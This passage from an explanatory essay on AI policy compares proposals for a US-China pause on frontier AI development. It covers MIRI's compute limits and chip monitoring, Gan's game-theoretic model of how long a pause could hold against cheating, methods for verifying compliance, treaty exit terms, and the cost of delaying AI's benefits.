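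This changes the estimate of delay for an American law. The earlier formula assumed that a rule covered every developer able to reach the dangerous threshold first. If foreign developers keep their speed and are *S* months behind, the delay is only the smaller of

(*D* − *L*) × (1/*f* − 1) and *S*.

The rule that halves the pace from January 2029 would gain seven months instead of 45 if it bound only American companies and the nearest Chinese developer was seven months behind. A stricter American rule would gain no more, because China would still reach the same point at the same time. The formula leaves out the possibility that China would follow the American example, or that Chinese developers would slow down with fewer American discoveries to copy.

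### Two proposals for a joint halt

MIRI's proposed agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would be unrestricted. Governments would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise weaken the compute limit. People could keep using existing AI.

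Members would enforce the limits by locating the world's AI chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 500 trillion useful operations per second, 16 would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to reach 10²², so the rule is strict for the largest runs and fairly loose for medium ones. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their superintelligence projects if necessary.

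Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They admit that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. The halt could last decades.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is less strict. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips, train large models only in audited facilities and make its research transparent.

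Plan A works only if both governments accept inspectors and no superhuman AI researcher arrives before the pause. On the AI Futures Project's own forecast of November 2026, one would probably arrive in 2027, two years before the two countries were due to sign an agreement. The plan would depend on developers slowing down in the meantime.

### How long a joint pause could hold

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to ask how long two rival countries would keep to a pause. In the model, AI capability runs from 0, where AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country covers this distance in 18 months. Computing capacity doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of the compute devoted to it. A rule would therefore have to cut a developer's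 research compute by three quarters to halve its research speed.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

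*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ* months.

As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and slows down. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In the full model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. This is twice MIRI's estimate, but it isn't new evidence against that estimate, because Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the diffusion rate to fit them.

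If both countries pause but continue their safety research, either could secretly resume development. The other would then have a limited time, the response window, to discover this and restart before losing its position. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, so a government that monitored only the models would not notice the response window shrinking.

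The model gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one caught in time falls back to the race. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ (1 − *q*) × 3.2 + *q* × 1.0,

which requires *q* to be at least 32 percent.

With *m* as the rate at which inspectors would discover cheating each month and *w* as the response window in months, the chance of discovery in time is

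*q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*).

A shorter window requires more monitoring, and monitoring at a rate of *m* discoveries a month reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months for *q* to reach 32 percent. The follower's window falls below that length after 18.9 months, and the countries would then rather race than accept enough monitoring.

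| Change to the baseline | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

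Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause run its full 36 months, though this is still two years shorter than the pause in Plan A. The agreement does not break down at month 31.8, because after that point the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

Cheating could also succeed often even when Gan's condition makes it unprofitable on average. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a cheating country would get away with it 68 percent of the time. Governments that feared a catastrophe would presumably insist on a higher chance of discovery and pay for more monitoring.

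Some domestic limits could also make the world less safe, according to the model. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 80 percent. If the leader adopts a ceiling on monthly risk, the chance that its own AI would cause a catastrophe, ignoring the follower, falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the worldwide chance rises to 97 percent. A rule that makes the leader do its research with older AI models, similar to the waiting period that Amodei proposes, raises the worldwide chance to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous, so the less careful follower catches up at a high level of capability.

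This result applies to those two rules as designed, not to domestic limits in general. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the worldwide chance falls to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. The 29 percent figure holds only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by defending against its systems. If it can't, the leader's pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

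Gan describes the inputs as illustrative assumptions, and no evidence establishes how much the two countries value survival or control. Small changes to the inputs greatly affect the results. If the payoffs use the high risks assumed in the rest of the model, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because at first a race is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even after catching the other country cheating. The conclusion that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate is more dependable than any of these dates. Governments could weaken that effect by limiting chip production as well as training.

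### Preparing to verify

Inspectors could start some of this work immediately. They could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to check that none are removed, according to Scher and Thiergart. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers also need no new technology. But counting chips does not show whether a developer is using them to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

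One way to tell training from serving customers is to restrict the connections between chips. Training across several groups of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while sending a text answer requires very little. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow link to the outside could serve customers but could not usefully join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could set this up with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors might also repeat parts of a declared computation in a data centre that both countries trusted, but no such data centre exists.

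Most of the other methods need years of research and development. The advanced method that would be quickest to develop is a tamper-resistant secure processor that attaches to existing chips and records what they do. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. If they began in December 2026, they might finish by the end of 2028, shortly before the next American president takes office, and would then have to install it in chips around the world. Governments that waited for a signed agreement before paying for this work would add those years to the regulatory lag. They could shorten the wait by giving inspectors more physical access, but that is politically harder.

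### How a pause would end

Countries may be reluctant to join a pause without knowing how it would end. Finke examined eight sets of international agreements, on subjects from warships to ozone, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty once it had served its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

For AI, it is hard to find a condition for ending a pause that is both accurate and easy to check. A fixed end date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers would prepare to race as it approached. A period without AI incidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict.

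Finke recommends a pause of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. In one study of 86 agreements, 72 percent had longer notice periods.

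A pause may also delay development by less time than the pause lasts. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses for 36 months reaches the top of the scale at month 39.6, only 21.6 months later than it would have without the pause. It covers the remaining distance in 3.6 months instead of 18 because it has accumulated eight times the research capacity. By the same equations, a five-year pause from the same starting point would delay arrival by about 43 months, and the final stretch would take only one month. Safety researchers would have had years to prepare, but very little time to react to anything unexpected. Relaxing the limits gradually, as Finke envisages, would avoid such rapid development after a pause.

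### The cost of delay

Slower AI development would also postpone its benefits. If advanced AI could find treatments for common diseases, some people it might have saved would die during a pause. Scher and colleagues say their own proposal would also hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some new opportunities for authoritarian government. They still prefer it to a race because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

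Whether a delay would save lives overall depends heavily on how likely AI is to cause extinction. About 60 million people die each year. For a rough comparison, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would lead to six million more deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10 percent, removing a hundredth of the risk would be enough to justify the delay, but for someone who puts it at 0.01 percent, even removing all of it would not be enough on these grounds.

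People who oppose delay can accept this arithmetic and still deny that time alone makes AI safer. Researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them, and they wouldn't have those models during a pause. Gan's model assumes that safety research works just as well on weaker AI, but even then the benefit depends on how the leader uses the time. In the model, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent if the leader spends it on safety research, but only to 71 percent if the leader devotes all its compute to customers. A law that only stopped training would let companies decide how to use the pause.
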